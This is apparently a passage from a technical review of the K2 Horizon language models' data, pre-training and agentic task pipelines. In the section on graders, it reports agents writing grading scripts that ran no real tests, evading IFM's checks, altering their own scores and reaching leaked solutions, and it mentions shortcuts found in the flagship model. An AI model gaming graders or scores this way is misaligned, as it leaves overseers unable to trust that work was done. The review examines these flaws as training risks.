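That is a good result, but the number of possible requests is weak evidence of how varied the answers are. Before IFM cleaned them, 73% of the programming tasks ended with "Good luck!", often followed by a rocket emoji. GPT-OSS kept producing this ending however IFM varied the requests. IFM could delete it because it was easy to see, but a repeated pattern of reasoning would be much harder to find.

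According to *It's All Training* (2026), the French AI company PleIAs got a narrow range of phrasings and formats when it prompted one large model with rotating instructions, so it trained a separate model to write the questions for its synthetic dataset. The random code and retrieved documents may have helped IFM avoid this problem, because they change the content of a request as well as its wording.

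To measure variety at scale, IFM wrote a compression program called WZIP. Compression saves space by storing repeated strings only once, so repetitive text shrinks more. The measure is the compression ratio:

$$r = \frac{\text{bytes before compression}}{\text{bytes after compression}}$$

For natural text, the compression ratio rises slowly as more documents are compressed together. The K2 Team found nearly the same trend for its grounded reasoning texts, while texts from an earlier version of the pipeline without search or knobs were clearly more repetitive. The comparison does not separate the effect of search from that of the knobs. Compression also detects repeated wording but not repeated ideas, so a thousand texts that make the same mistake in different words would still be measured as varied.

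### The argument for leaving answers unverified

IFM did not check most of the synthetic solutions. It did not compare the mathematical answers with reference answers or run the generated programs. It did remove solutions with defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as breaking off or repeating endlessly. For the instruction data, however, software could check requirements such as a word limit, and IFM kept only the answers that met all of them.

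The K2 Team argues that each token in a document is a separate lesson in what should follow the text before it. If a solution contains "2+2=5", the 5 is a wrong lesson, but the tokens around it are still right. A solution of several thousand tokens with a wrong final answer may contain many valid steps, and discarding it would lose them all and reduce the variety of the data. Filtering out wrong answers would also remove more of the hard problems than of the easy ones, because the teacher models fail more often on hard problems. The team concludes that the few wrong tokens are "ordinary label noise", which neural networks usually tolerate well.

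The teacher's errors may not be ordinary random noise. Random errors do little harm because they differ from one another, which leaves the correct answer as the most common one. But if GPT-OSS gets a theorem wrong, it may misapply it in the same way in thousands of solutions, and the new model will then be trained on a consistent but incorrect rule.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this difference directly. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the probability that the model gave to all the solutions in the test:

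$$s = \frac{p}{p + q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the correct solution, and $q_1$ to $q_n$ are the probabilities of the $n$ wrong ones.

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, a modest preference for correct answers. With one false rule applied consistently, it scored 48.8%, a small shortfall that Krestnikov attributes to the length of the answers. Larger models, of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, scored 54.5% to 56.8% with random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% with the consistent rule. Correct answers were preferred to one false rule of a different construction, so consistency may not be the only factor.

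Frequency mattered a great deal for consistent errors. When consistently wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model preferred the wrong solution in 72% of pairs. These models are much smaller than K2 Horizon, and Krestnikov makes no claims about production models. Still, the results suggest that IFM's argument holds where the teachers are usually right and fails where they are consistently wrong.

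Using two teachers from different developers for the same mathematics problems reduces this risk somewhat, because the data can include a correct solution alongside one teacher's mistake. The programming solutions came from only one teacher. IFM also had GPT-OSS turn the Qwen3 mathematics solutions into study guides and dialogues, which produced another 2.1 trillion tokens from the original 800 billion. An error that GPT-OSS did not correct could appear in several forms, each written as if it were correct.

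The models scored well in mathematics despite training on unverified solutions, but verified solutions might have worked better. IFM could test this by training two small models on equal amounts of text, one with all the solutions and the other with only those that reach the known answer. It has reference answers for at least 8.1 million of its hardest problems, but the K2 Team reports no such experiment. In later training, IFM also left most task trajectories unverified, but repeated the correct ones in the final phase.

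### Other research on model-written text

The best-known danger of training on synthetic text is model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes it as a loss of contact with the original data, in which rare events disappear and the model's behaviour narrows. The clearest cases involve models trained on their own output over several generations. IFM's models were trained on the output of other developers' models, alongside several trillion tokens of human writing, so those cases are weak evidence about how synthetic text affected them.

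Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, studied a more similar situation. They trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on different mixtures of web pages and model-written text. Models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text brought no such gain, and training only on textbook-style text gave noticeably worse results. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%, and high shares worked less well for larger models. Some textbook mixtures also showed the patterns that theories of model collapse predict.

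K2 Horizon's share of synthetic text is well above 30%, and its largest models are far bigger than any in that study. However, Kang and colleagues tested their models on predicting ordinary English, not mathematics or code, where IFM used much of its synthetic data. Their result is a good reason to keep plenty of natural web text, but it can't show that IFM's proportions were wrong.

PleIAs went much further than IFM and trained models on synthetic text alone. Its dataset has almost 80 billion tokens, mostly answers based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on it scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than identical models trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDF documents, even after the other two had extra training in answering questions. But the PleIAs models did much worse than Qwen3-0.6B on tests where broad web knowledge helps.

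*It's All Training* warns that a teacher model's unverified errors can enter the training data, and its main protection against them is grounding. IFM's 3.18 trillion tokens of text based on retrieved documents have similar protection, as long as the documents are right, but its mathematical and programming solutions do not. PleIAs also designed a fifth of its factual questions to call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to give them.

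### Choosing the mix

IFM compared three mixtures of the same sources in different proportions to decide how much of each kind of text to use. The third, which the K2 Team calls "SFT-heavy", has more instruction data of the kind normally used in fine-tuning.

| Category (% of tokens) | Web-heavy | Mathematics-heavy | Instruction-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 36.8 | 24.5 | 23.0 |
| Pretrain-Behaviors | 16.4 | 12.5 | 19.0 |
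| Source code | 13.4 | 11.5 | 10.0 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 12.7 | 23.9 | 20.0 |
| Code reasoning | 11.6 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| Other languages | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Instruction data | 4.1 | 8.6 | 13.1 |

IFM chose the web-heavy mix even though it came last in tests on small models. In runs with 1.5 billion parameters, it averaged 36.6 on 13 benchmarks, while the instruction-heavy mix came first with 40.5. The usual approach is to choose the mix that does best in such runs, but IFM expected the ranking to change in larger models and had a method for predicting this.

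The method has two stages. In the first, IFM trained 33 small models on each mix, with 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters and at most 59 billion tokens. It measured how well they predicted held-out texts of various kinds, in bits per byte:

$$L = \frac{\log_2(\text{perplexity})}{\text{bytes per token}}$$

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and dividing by the bytes per token makes models with different tokenizers comparable. For each kind of text, IFM fitted a curve that relates $L$ to model size and training length. It then extended the curves to the planned model sizes and 20 trillion training tokens.

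The second stage turns these losses into benchmark scores. For each benchmark $b$, IFM fitted a linear formula:

$$\hat{S}_b = w_{b,0} + \sum_j w_{b,j} L_j$$

Here $L_j$ are the losses on ten sets of held-out text, plus the model's loss on its own answers to the benchmark's questions. The fitting method, Lasso, sets many weights $w_{b,j}$ to zero, so each prediction uses only the few losses that matter most. IFM fitted the formulas on earlier experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

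| Average score | Measured, 1.5B | Predicted, 3.6B | Predicted, 7.0B | Predicted, 31.2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 36.6 | 51.8 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| Instruction-heavy | 40.5 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 55.1 |
| Web-heavy lead | −3.9 | +2.2 | +2.3 | +2.3 |

The mathematics-heavy mix was close behind the winner, with a predicted 56.7 at 31.2 billion parameters.

The idea is sensible, but it extrapolates very far. The largest planned model was about 20 times the size of the largest one in the first stage, and the training run was about 340 times as long. The small models had at most 60 training tokens per parameter, while the planned 3.6B model had more than 5,000. The K2 Team gives no margin of error for the predicted lead of about two points.

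The team's explanation for the reversal also fits the numbers poorly. It says that web text becomes more useful as models grow, but the predicted lead barely changes between 3.6 and 31.2 billion parameters. The change of ranking must therefore come from something else, perhaps the much longer training or an error in the method. The team could have checked the method by predicting the scores of the 1.5B runs and seeing whether the instruction-heavy mix came first, as it did in reality, but it reports no such check. It also did not train a large model on either losing mix, so the prediction it used to choose the mix remains untested.

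A wrong choice would probably have done little harm. The team reports that the largest gains came from new and varied data, and that adjusting the proportions mattered less. Keeping more web text is also consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that larger models benefit less from high shares of synthetic text.

For the four models with the shared corpus, IFM moved about four percentage points from web text to mathematics and other languages. The flagship's training began before all the data was ready, so its first 7.05 trillion tokens contained less web text and more source code than the team later wanted. For the remaining 8.05 trillion, IFM raised the share of web text and replaced some of the source code with code reasoning, so that the overall proportions would match the other models'.

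### Removing benchmark questions

Contamination was a concern after the dispute over K2 Think. IFM searched all its training data for questions from 208 benchmarks, using a modified Ai2 tool. The tool finds sequences of eight tokens that a document shares with a test item, extends each match as far as possible and scores the overlap. Rare phrases count for more than common ones, and short questions need a closer match. IFM deleted the whole document if the score reached 0.85 out of 1.

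The K2 Team searched the training data for matches with only 18 of the 208 benchmarks. It removed 88,625 documents containing 197,149 matches, 85% of which involved MMLU or its harder version, MMLU-Pro. Another 8,462 documents in the instruction data and the Arabic corpus were still awaiting removal when the team compiled its figures. No dataset had matches in more than 0.026% of its documents. The team found no matches for GPQA Diamond or AIME 2025.

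Those low rates apply only to nearly literal copies. The K2 Team acknowledges that the tool misses paraphrased or translated questions. This matters more for K2 Horizon than for a model trained mainly on ordinary web pages, because much of its corpus is text that models have rephrased, translated or turned into dialogues. If a web page contained a test question, the search could have missed a rewritten version of it.

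The K2 Team describes the 18 benchmarks as the ones on which it reports results, but the list omits HellaSwag, IFEval and all the agentic benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, that IFM uses to promote the models. The decontamination figures therefore support the scores for general knowledge and mathematics much better than those for agentic tasks.

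## How did pre-training go, and could others repeat it?

IFM pre-trained four of the six models with few interruptions. Training was less stable for the flagship and the 7B, and IFM had to return each to an earlier checkpoint about forty times. Another group with enough chips could follow the recipe and get a similar model, though nobody outside IFM can rerun the training exactly. For the 0.9B, a single server would be enough.

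### Learning rate and weight decay

Too high a learning rate makes training unstable, and too low a rate wastes computation. Trying many rates at full size would cost too much, so the K2 Team tried them on small dense models. The best rate fell roughly with the square root of the number of active parameters $N$:

$$\eta_{\text{best}} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

A model with four times as many active parameters therefore gets about half the learning rate. The peak is 0.0003 for the 7B model and 0.00015 for the 32B.

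Using active rather than total parameters assumes that extra experts don't change the best rate. The team checked this on six-layer models with 4 to 128 experts and found no clear trend. The dense model and the sparsest one did best at the same rate. But batch sizes and training lengths also varied between these runs, so the check was weak.

The evidence for the flagship's batch size was thin too. IFM first aimed for about as many tokens per step as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained on a similar amount of text, but halved the batch after small tests on three models. In those tests, halving it lowered the final training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%. On held-out text the gain was at most 1.1%, and one model got slightly worse.

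At each step, the training software also shrinks every parameter slightly. This is called weight decay, and it makes the influence of older updates fade. How fast it fades depends on the learning rate $\eta$, the strength of the decay $\lambda$ and the number of steps $T$. For AdamW, the standard training algorithm that IFM used, the three combine into a timescale:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta \lambda T}$$

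At a constant learning rate, $\tau$ is the fraction of the run after which an update has faded to about 37% of its original strength. For the 32B it is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{0.00015 \times 0.06 \times 1{,}100{,}000} \approx 0.10$$

An update to the 32B thus fades to 37% after about 111,000 steps, or 2.2 trillion tokens.

Models trained on more tokens per parameter need a shorter timescale, $\tau$. The K2 Team made $\tau$ inversely proportional to the square root of tokens per parameter, so the product of $\tau$ and that square root should be about the same for every model. The 32B was trained on 680 tokens per active parameter with a $\tau$ of 0.10, so its product is $0.10 \times \sqrt{680}$, or about 2.6.

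| Model | Peak learning rate | Weight decay | Tokens per step | Steps | Tokens per active parameter | $\tau$ | $\tau \times$ square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7B | 0.0004 | 0.06 | 19.9 million | 1.1 million | 5,800 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| 7B | 0.0003 | 0.06 | 19.9 million | 1.1 million | 3,200 | 0.05 | 2.8 |
| 32B | 0.00015 | 0.06 | 19.9 million | 1.1 million | 680 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| 36B-A4B | 0.0004 | 0.06 | 19.9 million | 1.1 million | 4,700 | 0.04 | 2.6 |
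| 375B-A23B | 0.00014 | 0.073 | 33.6 million | 0.45 million | 640 | 0.22 | 5.5 |

The flagship's value is about twice the others'. According to the *K2-V2* report, badly chosen timescales made loss spikes more frequent in small runs, so the higher value may have contributed to the flagship's instability. It can't be the whole explanation, because the 7B fits the rule and was also unstable.

### Averaging checkpoints instead of lowering the rate

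For every model except the 0.9B, IFM held the learning rate at its peak and averaged the last few checkpoints, parameter by parameter. Most developers instead lower the rate towards the end of pre-training, since smaller steps let the model settle. This requires them to fix the end point in advance, and if they find more data later, they have to go back to a checkpoint from before the decline.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, explain why averaging can replace a decline. Take four equally spaced checkpoints, $\theta_0$ to $\theta_3$, and let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ be the changes from each one to the next. Their average is

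$$\frac{\theta_0+\theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3}{4} = \theta_0 + \tfrac{3}{4}u_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}u_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}u_3$$

The later a change was made, the less it contributes to the average, much as if the learning rate had been falling. The match is only approximate, because training at a lower rate would have produced different updates.

Tian and colleagues tested the idea on a mixture-of-experts model that had already processed 10.2 trillion tokens. They trained it on 400 billion more, once with a falling learning rate and once with a constant rate and checkpoint averaging. Averaging scored 64.0 on their overall benchmark average, compared with 62.7 for the falling rate. The amount of training the average covered mattered more than the number of checkpoints in it. IFM's averages cover about 150 billion tokens for the flagship, 240 billion for the 3.7B and 7B, and 500 billion for the 32B and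 36B-A4B.

IFM still used the ordinary learning-rate decline in the first stage of mid-training, raising the rate back to its peak and then lowering it steadily to a tenth of that value.

### Mid-training from 32K to 512K tokens

The five larger models went through the same four stages.

| Stage | Context length (tokens) | Training tokens | Learning rate | Rotary base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32K | 1.1 trillion | Falls from the peak to 10% | 1 million |
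| 2 | 128K | 0.5 trillion | 10% of the peak | 10 million |
| 3 | 512K | 0.11 trillion | 10% of the peak | 10 million |
| 4 | 512K | 0.2 trillion | 10% of the peak | 10 million |

The rotary base controls how quickly the positional embedding rotates queries and keys. IFM raised it from its pre-training value of 500,000 so that the model could still distinguish distant positions. Long texts also need more memory during training, so the software split each text across several chips, using a 16-way split in the 512K stages of the 7B and 32B.

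K2-V2's first and longest mid-training stage kept the 8K context used in pre-training, according to the *K2-V2* report. For K2 Horizon, IFM lengthened the context from the start of mid-training and added agentic trajectories at the same time.

Between the end of stage 1 and the end of stage 4, the flagship's score rose from 70.7% to 84.9% on GPQA Diamond and from 81.3% to 92.5% on AIME 2026, but only from 89.1% to 89.5% on MMLU. The data, the context length and the amount of training all changed between stages, so these scores don't show which change helped.

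### Four matching loss curves

Different models reach different final losses, so their raw loss curves are hard to compare. The K2 Team divided each model's loss by its final loss and plotted the result against the share of training completed. The curves for the 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models nearly coincide.

*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect "collapse" and uses it to find faults. In one run, the ordinary loss curve showed a problem only after 90% of training. Comparing it with a smaller model's curve showed that the problem began at about 60%, when the job restarted on different machines. The cause was a numerical error in the software that calculates the loss.

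The K2 Team describes its four curves as a production-scale test of this method, but the test is not strict. Bergsma and colleagues got matching curves by keeping the number of tokens per parameter, the timescale and the shape of the learning rate schedule the same across models. IFM kept only the shape of the schedule the same, and its tokens per parameter varied more than eightfold.

The curves may match simply because all four models were trained on far more than the 20 or so tokens per parameter that make the most efficient use of computation. When a model gets that many tokens per parameter, its curve falls early and then flattens. Four curves that are nearly flat for most of the run, and that end at the same point by construction, can't differ much.

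### Loss spikes and rollbacks

The next table uses the spike-counting method from K2-V2, in which consecutive abnormal steps count as one spike. A rollback is a return to a checkpoint older than the latest one.

| Run | Spikes in the final history | Spikes on abandoned branches | Share in the first 40% of the run | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 | 6,005 |
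| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B-A4B | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 | 3,761 |

Most of K2-V2's spikes came early in training. In K2 Horizon, spikes continued throughout training in every model except the 0.9B, the only one whose learning rate fell during pre-training. The K2 Team suspects that the other models' constant high learning rate made the spikes persist. That is plausible, but the 0.9B also differs from the others in size, data and length of training.

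The 7B and the 32B received identical batches, yet the 7B needed more than three times as many rollbacks, so difficult text can't be the only cause of the rollbacks. The order of the data may still matter. The 7B and the 32B had 56 rollbacks between them, while the two models trained in the other order had six. With only two models per order, this could be a coincidence.

When IFM changed the flagship's data mix between the two phases, it kept the parameters, discarded the optimizer state, and raised the learning rate back to its peak over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped from 0.88 to 1.10 at the change and ended at 0.98. The new text may have been harder to predict, so the higher loss does not mean the model got worse.

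The loss monitor carried over from K2-V2 ran every half hour, with a lower limit of 0.97 over ten consecutive steps and an upper limit of 1.2. These limits suit the first phase. In the second phase, the normal loss was around 1, so the lower limit would have filtered out very little unless engineers raised it.

Half of the loss spikes in the flagship's first phase lasted four steps or fewer, and training usually recovered without intervention. Some were much worse. In one, the loss began climbing at step 84,114, rose from 0.9 to 5.4, and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The run went back about 2,500 steps, to step 82,001, and passed the same point normally on the second attempt.

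The hardest stretch came near the end of that phase. Around step 199,555 the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 ten times. Six of these attempts reached step 199,538, and in five of them the loss spiked within the next few steps. Going back further, to step 196,000, got the run past this point, but new spikes followed a few hundred steps later. The run then resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, until engineers went back to step 200,000.

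The monitor could keep restarting from the same checkpoint because it had no restart limit. The K2 Team says this was deliberate, since an engineer can recognize a bad checkpoint from repeated failures. The episode suggests that the text alone did not cause the spikes. If the replay from step 196,000 used the same batches, as resumed runs normally do, the model trained on them without spiking once its parameters were slightly different.

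An early warning of spikes would have saved much of this work. The K2 Team found that the size of the gradient, the set of corrections that the software calculates at each step, predicted spikes only in the last ten steps beforehand. In those steps, a gradient one standard deviation above normal nearly doubled the odds of a spike, but the spike may already have begun by then. Marin, another open training project, found that jumps in the size of the parameter updates always came before loss spikes in its own 32B run, but limiting the updates and skipping abnormal steps made little difference.

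### Benchmark drops without a loss spike

A model's benchmark scores can drop sharply even when its loss curve is smooth. At step 20,000 of its first mid-training stage, the 3.7B model's score fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro and about 15 on GSM8K, while the loss stayed normal. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested. The flagship had smaller drops of the same kind in its last mid-training stage.

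*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found similar swings in two other fully open families, Olmo 3 and Apertus. In one test, the prompt gives sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer is not 4. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 got 81% of the final sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

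The 3.7B's drops may have a different cause. Wen and colleagues designed their tests to make a model likely to follow a superficial pattern, and the same models' scores on common benchmarks stayed stable. Their tests also compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so a model could not fail just by writing its answer in an unexpected format. The 3.7B may have failed that way. If IFM has published the checkpoint in question, reading its answers would show whether it did.

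### How much computation it took

The formula $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is active parameters and $D$ is pre-training tokens, gives about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations for the flagship and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for the dense 32B. By this estimate, the 32B took about twice as much computation to pre-train as the flagship, which has ten times as many total parameters.

IFM trained the family on NVIDIA H200 chips, which can perform about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format used for most of the arithmetic. Real training runs reach only part of that speed. Lambda's *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques*, a page from a company that rents out such chips, gives 35% to 45% as the normal range. At 40%, the time in hours is

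$$\text{H200 hours} = \frac{C}{9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.40 \times 3600}$$

| Model | Pre-training operations | H200 hours at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 2.7 × 10²² | 19,000 |
| 3.7B | 5.0 × 10²³ | 350,000 |
| 7B | 9.1 × 10²³ | 640,000 |
| 32B | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 million |
| 36B-A4B | 6.1 × 10²³ | 430,000 |
| 375B-A23B | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 million |
| Total | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 million |

Pre-training would take about four months for the 32B model and about two months for the flagship on 1,024 chips. A university group with 64 chips could repeat the 3.7B run in seven or eight months, and a single server with eight chips could repeat the 0.9B run in a little over three months.

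These figures are estimates, not IFM's records. The flagship probably took more chip-hours than the table shows, because mixture-of-experts models tend to use chips less efficiently. Across the normal range of chip utilization, the total varies from 5.3 million chip-hours at 45% to 6.8 million at 35%.

The whole project used more compute than the table shows. By the same formula, mid-training adds about 9% for the four models trained on the shared corpus and 13% for the flagship, not counting the extra attention computation on long texts. The table also leaves out post-training, small-scale experiments, the generation of about 10 trillion synthetic tokens and the training that IFM discarded, including 2% of the 7B's run in its largest rollback alone.

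### What outsiders can repeat

MBZUAI promised "greater access and reproducibility" in its launch statement. IFM has published the settings, software, logs and much of the text used in pre-training, which is most of what another group would need to repeat it. A group training a new 3.7B model with these materials could compare its loss with IFM's log throughout the run and notice a mistake early. The new model would be similar but not identical, because some datasets are missing and the new run would have its own spikes and rollbacks.

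Continuing from one of IFM's checkpoints is much cheaper. The inventory lists no optimizer states, but this seems to be a small obstacle, because the flagship's second phase began without them and needed only a short warm-up. The constant learning rate also helps, because a researcher can branch off at any point in pre-training without first having to raise it again.

Some experiments need the optimizer states. Wen and colleagues loaded them for Olmo 3 to check whether one more training step would change the model's behaviour. It did not, which ruled out one explanation for the swings. Outsiders could not run this check on K2 Horizon with the files in the inventory.

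Loss spikes are also harder to study in K2 Horizon than in IFM's earlier work. For K2-65B, LLM360's *K2 Loss Spike 2* includes each checkpoint from a spike and the normal checkpoint for the same point in training. The K2 Horizon inventory lists no such pairs, so researchers have the loss curves of the spikes but probably not the checkpoints from them.

### Research with the checkpoints

K2 Horizon's most unusual feature for researchers is its two pairs of models trained on identical batches. The 3.7B and the 36B-A4B also had the same learning rate and weight decay, so they allow a close comparison of a dense model with a mixture of experts. A researcher could pick a rare fact, find the steps when it appeared in the training data, and test whether the mixture of experts learned it sooner or retained it longer than the dense model.

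The 7B and the 32B can likewise be compared to test the effect of size, although their learning rates differ. Comparisons between models from different pairs are harder to interpret because both the model and the data order change. To isolate the effect of order, IFM would have had to train the same model twice, with the data in two different orders.

Pythia, a set of models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, had already used identical batches, with the same data in the same order at every size. Its largest model, however, has 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. K2 Horizon extends the method to 22 trillion tokens and to mixtures of experts.

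The older collections are better for studying the start of training. For example, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 11 Pythia checkpoints from the first 512 steps. Ai2 has published 267 checkpoints for its one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) uses 30 of them. Ai2 has also released a separate series from that model's early training, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps over the first 76 billion tokens. If the 7B's published checkpoints are evenly spaced, those 76 billion tokens would all fall between two of them.

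Such studies can need little compute. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports that its main experiments took about six hours on an Apple machine. They cover the early OLMo 2 series and several checkpoints of the 7B Olmo 3. The same approach would suit K2 Horizon's smaller models.

No outside study of K2 Horizon's intermediate checkpoints seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but the technical report had been out for less than three weeks by then.

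IFM itself did the first work that builds on the family, together with Cerebras and the Abu Dhabi company Inception. *Jais 3* (2026) describes Arabic versions of all six models, which were made by training the finished K2 Horizon models further on Arabic and English text. The Arabic versions score 9 to 35 points higher than the originals on the developers' average of Arabic tests. The developers mixed in some of K2 Horizon's mid-training data to keep the models from losing their other abilities.

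*Jais 3* says that others can repeat this adaptation because every part of the starting point is public. But the mid-training data is not public, so an outside group would need a substitute, which might not protect the models' abilities as well.

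## How were the models trained to carry out tasks?

Most of the K2 Horizon models' skill at tasks comes from imitating other models. For mid-training and post-training, the K2 Team assembled 106 million documents and trajectories, totaling 1.17 trillion tokens. IFM's own programs produced three quarters of the trajectories, and the rest came from public datasets. The flagship and the three smallest models also went through reinforcement learning, but most of the flagship's largest gains came afterwards, in a final round of imitation.

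Many developers keep agentic records for post-training, but IFM mixed them with long ordinary documents from the start of mid-training.

### From a pull request to a training task

Much of the coding data comes from PRism, IFM's collection of GitHub pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, together with the discussion about it. An accepted pull request contains both a real problem and a working solution.

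One record in PRism comes from a small Python game. The pull request has the unhelpful title "Fix: qol". Across eight files, its author fixed some of the game's behaviour and added sound effects. A record like this goes through four steps:

1. IFM's software pieces the record together from a public archive of GitHub events. It keeps changes that the project merged into its main branch, that touch at most 15 files and that do more than update version numbers. It then fetches the code from before and after the change.
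2. A language model labels the record. It marked the game's pull request as both a bug fix and a new feature.
3. GPT-OSS-120B reads the change and writes an assignment that asks for the same result without mentioning the pull request.
4. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, attempts the assignment in a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds the project as it was before the change. IFM records its reasoning, its commands and their results.

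IFM produced 2.3 million trajectories totaling 70 billion tokens, all for mid-training. It did not check the solutions, so it tried to control the difficulty of the assignments instead. An assignment could be anything from a one-sentence request to a plan that named the files and functions to change. Assignments usually gave many hints for large changes and few for small ones.

Reinforcement learning also needs an automatic test, and IFM filtered these tasks more strictly. It dropped projects with fewer than six stars (GitHub users' bookmarks). An agent running on Qwen3.5-397B then built the sandbox and wrote a grading script. IFM accepted the pair only if the script failed on the original code and passed after the human developers' change was applied. Another model then attempted the task, and a judge model checked the attempt for signs of a broken environment. About 64,000 tasks passed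 these checks, and IFM rated 38,000 of them good enough for reinforcement learning.

IFM also turned 14.6 million pull requests into training text. Qwen3.5-397B wrote the thoughts a developer might have had before each edit, but all the code is real. These documents contain 181 billion tokens, far more than the recorded attempts do.

The models' coding scores are also open to question, because these documents could have put some of the actual fixes for SWE-bench Verified problems in the training text. The benchmark consists of problems that developers fixed in public GitHub pull requests. The documents cover pull requests from 2020 to 2024, and the K2 Team's listed selection rules do not exclude the benchmark's projects. Searching the PRism records for those projects would show whether the fixes were included, but IFM has not published the records.

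### Graders that tested nothing

The check on grading scripts had a loophole, because the same agent built the sandbox and wrote the script. In IFM's first runs, the agent often wrote a script that only looked for some trivial sign of the solution and never ran the project's tests. Such a script fails before the change and passes after it, as a proper one does. IFM added automatic checks for the common tricks, but the agent got around those too. IFM then had a separate model read each script and the record of its run to confirm that the result depended on real tests.

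Other weaknesses were in the systems around the tasks. In one set of science tasks, agents had enough control over their sandbox to alter their own scores, until IFM restricted their permissions. IFM also gave its sandboxes a GitHub access key that mistakenly allowed access to its private repositories, where agents could find solutions. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, so each of these flaws could have led a model to learn to cheat. An audit of the finished flagship model found some shortcuts of this kind.

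### Search, office and science tasks

For search tasks, a program follows links from one Wikipedia article to another and turns the chain into a question that describes the intermediate subjects without naming them. IFM keeps a question only if a strong model without search fails eight times, which shows that the question requires searching, and an agent with search succeeds at least once in eight attempts, which shows that the answer can be found. Mid-training also included 1.84 million longer research conversations, totaling 116 billion tokens.

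Office tasks start from real spreadsheets, reports and slides. IFM collected about 115,000 of these files from public websites and found another 1.3 million in the PRism projects. A model writes a request around one or more files, often as an e-mail from a manager, and another model produces the requested document or calculation. The two collections contain about 484,000 recorded attempts.

A coding agent built 9,220 science tasks from Stack Exchange questions and research papers. When no model could solve a task, the reason was often a faulty grader rather than a hard problem. If the reference solution and the grader contained the same wrong formula, the grader would accept the wrong answer and reject every correct one. So IFM added an independent check that puts the expected answer back into the original problem.

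The most elaborate pipeline simulates a research community. Ten agents, all running on Kimi K3, compete for about 1,500 open problems, write papers together and pay each other in coins. The pipeline produced 0.73 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the task data, so it probably had little effect on the models.

### The teachers and their habits

Qwen3.5-397B wrote most of the coding trajectories for mid-training and answered questions about long documents. For the final supervised stage, IFM relied mainly on two newer models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The K2 Team reports that the change improved its models.

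Kimi K3 is a strong teacher. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can research the inner workings of language models, it scored 65.8, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (65.4) but below the human expert reference (85.6). This is only one kind of task, but it suggests that the teacher did not keep K2 Horizon far below the leading models of the time.

In all the early coding trajectories, the project was in a folder called `/workspace`, so the trained model kept looking for that folder even when the project was somewhere else. On tasks that did not state the location, the model used twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40%. IFM had varied the assignments in dozens of ways but had overlooked the sandbox. From the fourth stage of mid-training, IFM used versions of the trajectories with different folders and added a step in which the agent checks where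 it is.

Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash often refer in their reasoning to a "desired oververbosity" level that nobody has given them. In one snapshot of IFM's synthetic data, 9.2% of examples contained such a reference. Many of the teacher models also call themselves Claude or ChatGPT. IFM's filter, a program named `process_entry`, rejects both kinds of example, along with malformed tool calls and attempts that get stuck in loops. One attempt that had passed every earlier check repeated the same useless action 819 times, with new reasoning each time.

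The filter works well for habits that someone has noticed and can describe in a rule. A teacher's usual way of planning, or its tendency to stop testing too early, leaves no marker that a rule could detect. The K2 Team also accepts that the filter lets incorrect attempts through, and argues that a failed attempt can still demonstrate useful behaviour, such as exploring a project or recovering from an error.

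### Getting better records than the teacher's own

A model trained to imitate a teacher model's recorded attempts usually becomes no better than the teacher. IFM's main way around this limit was to show the teacher something different from what IFM put in the training record.

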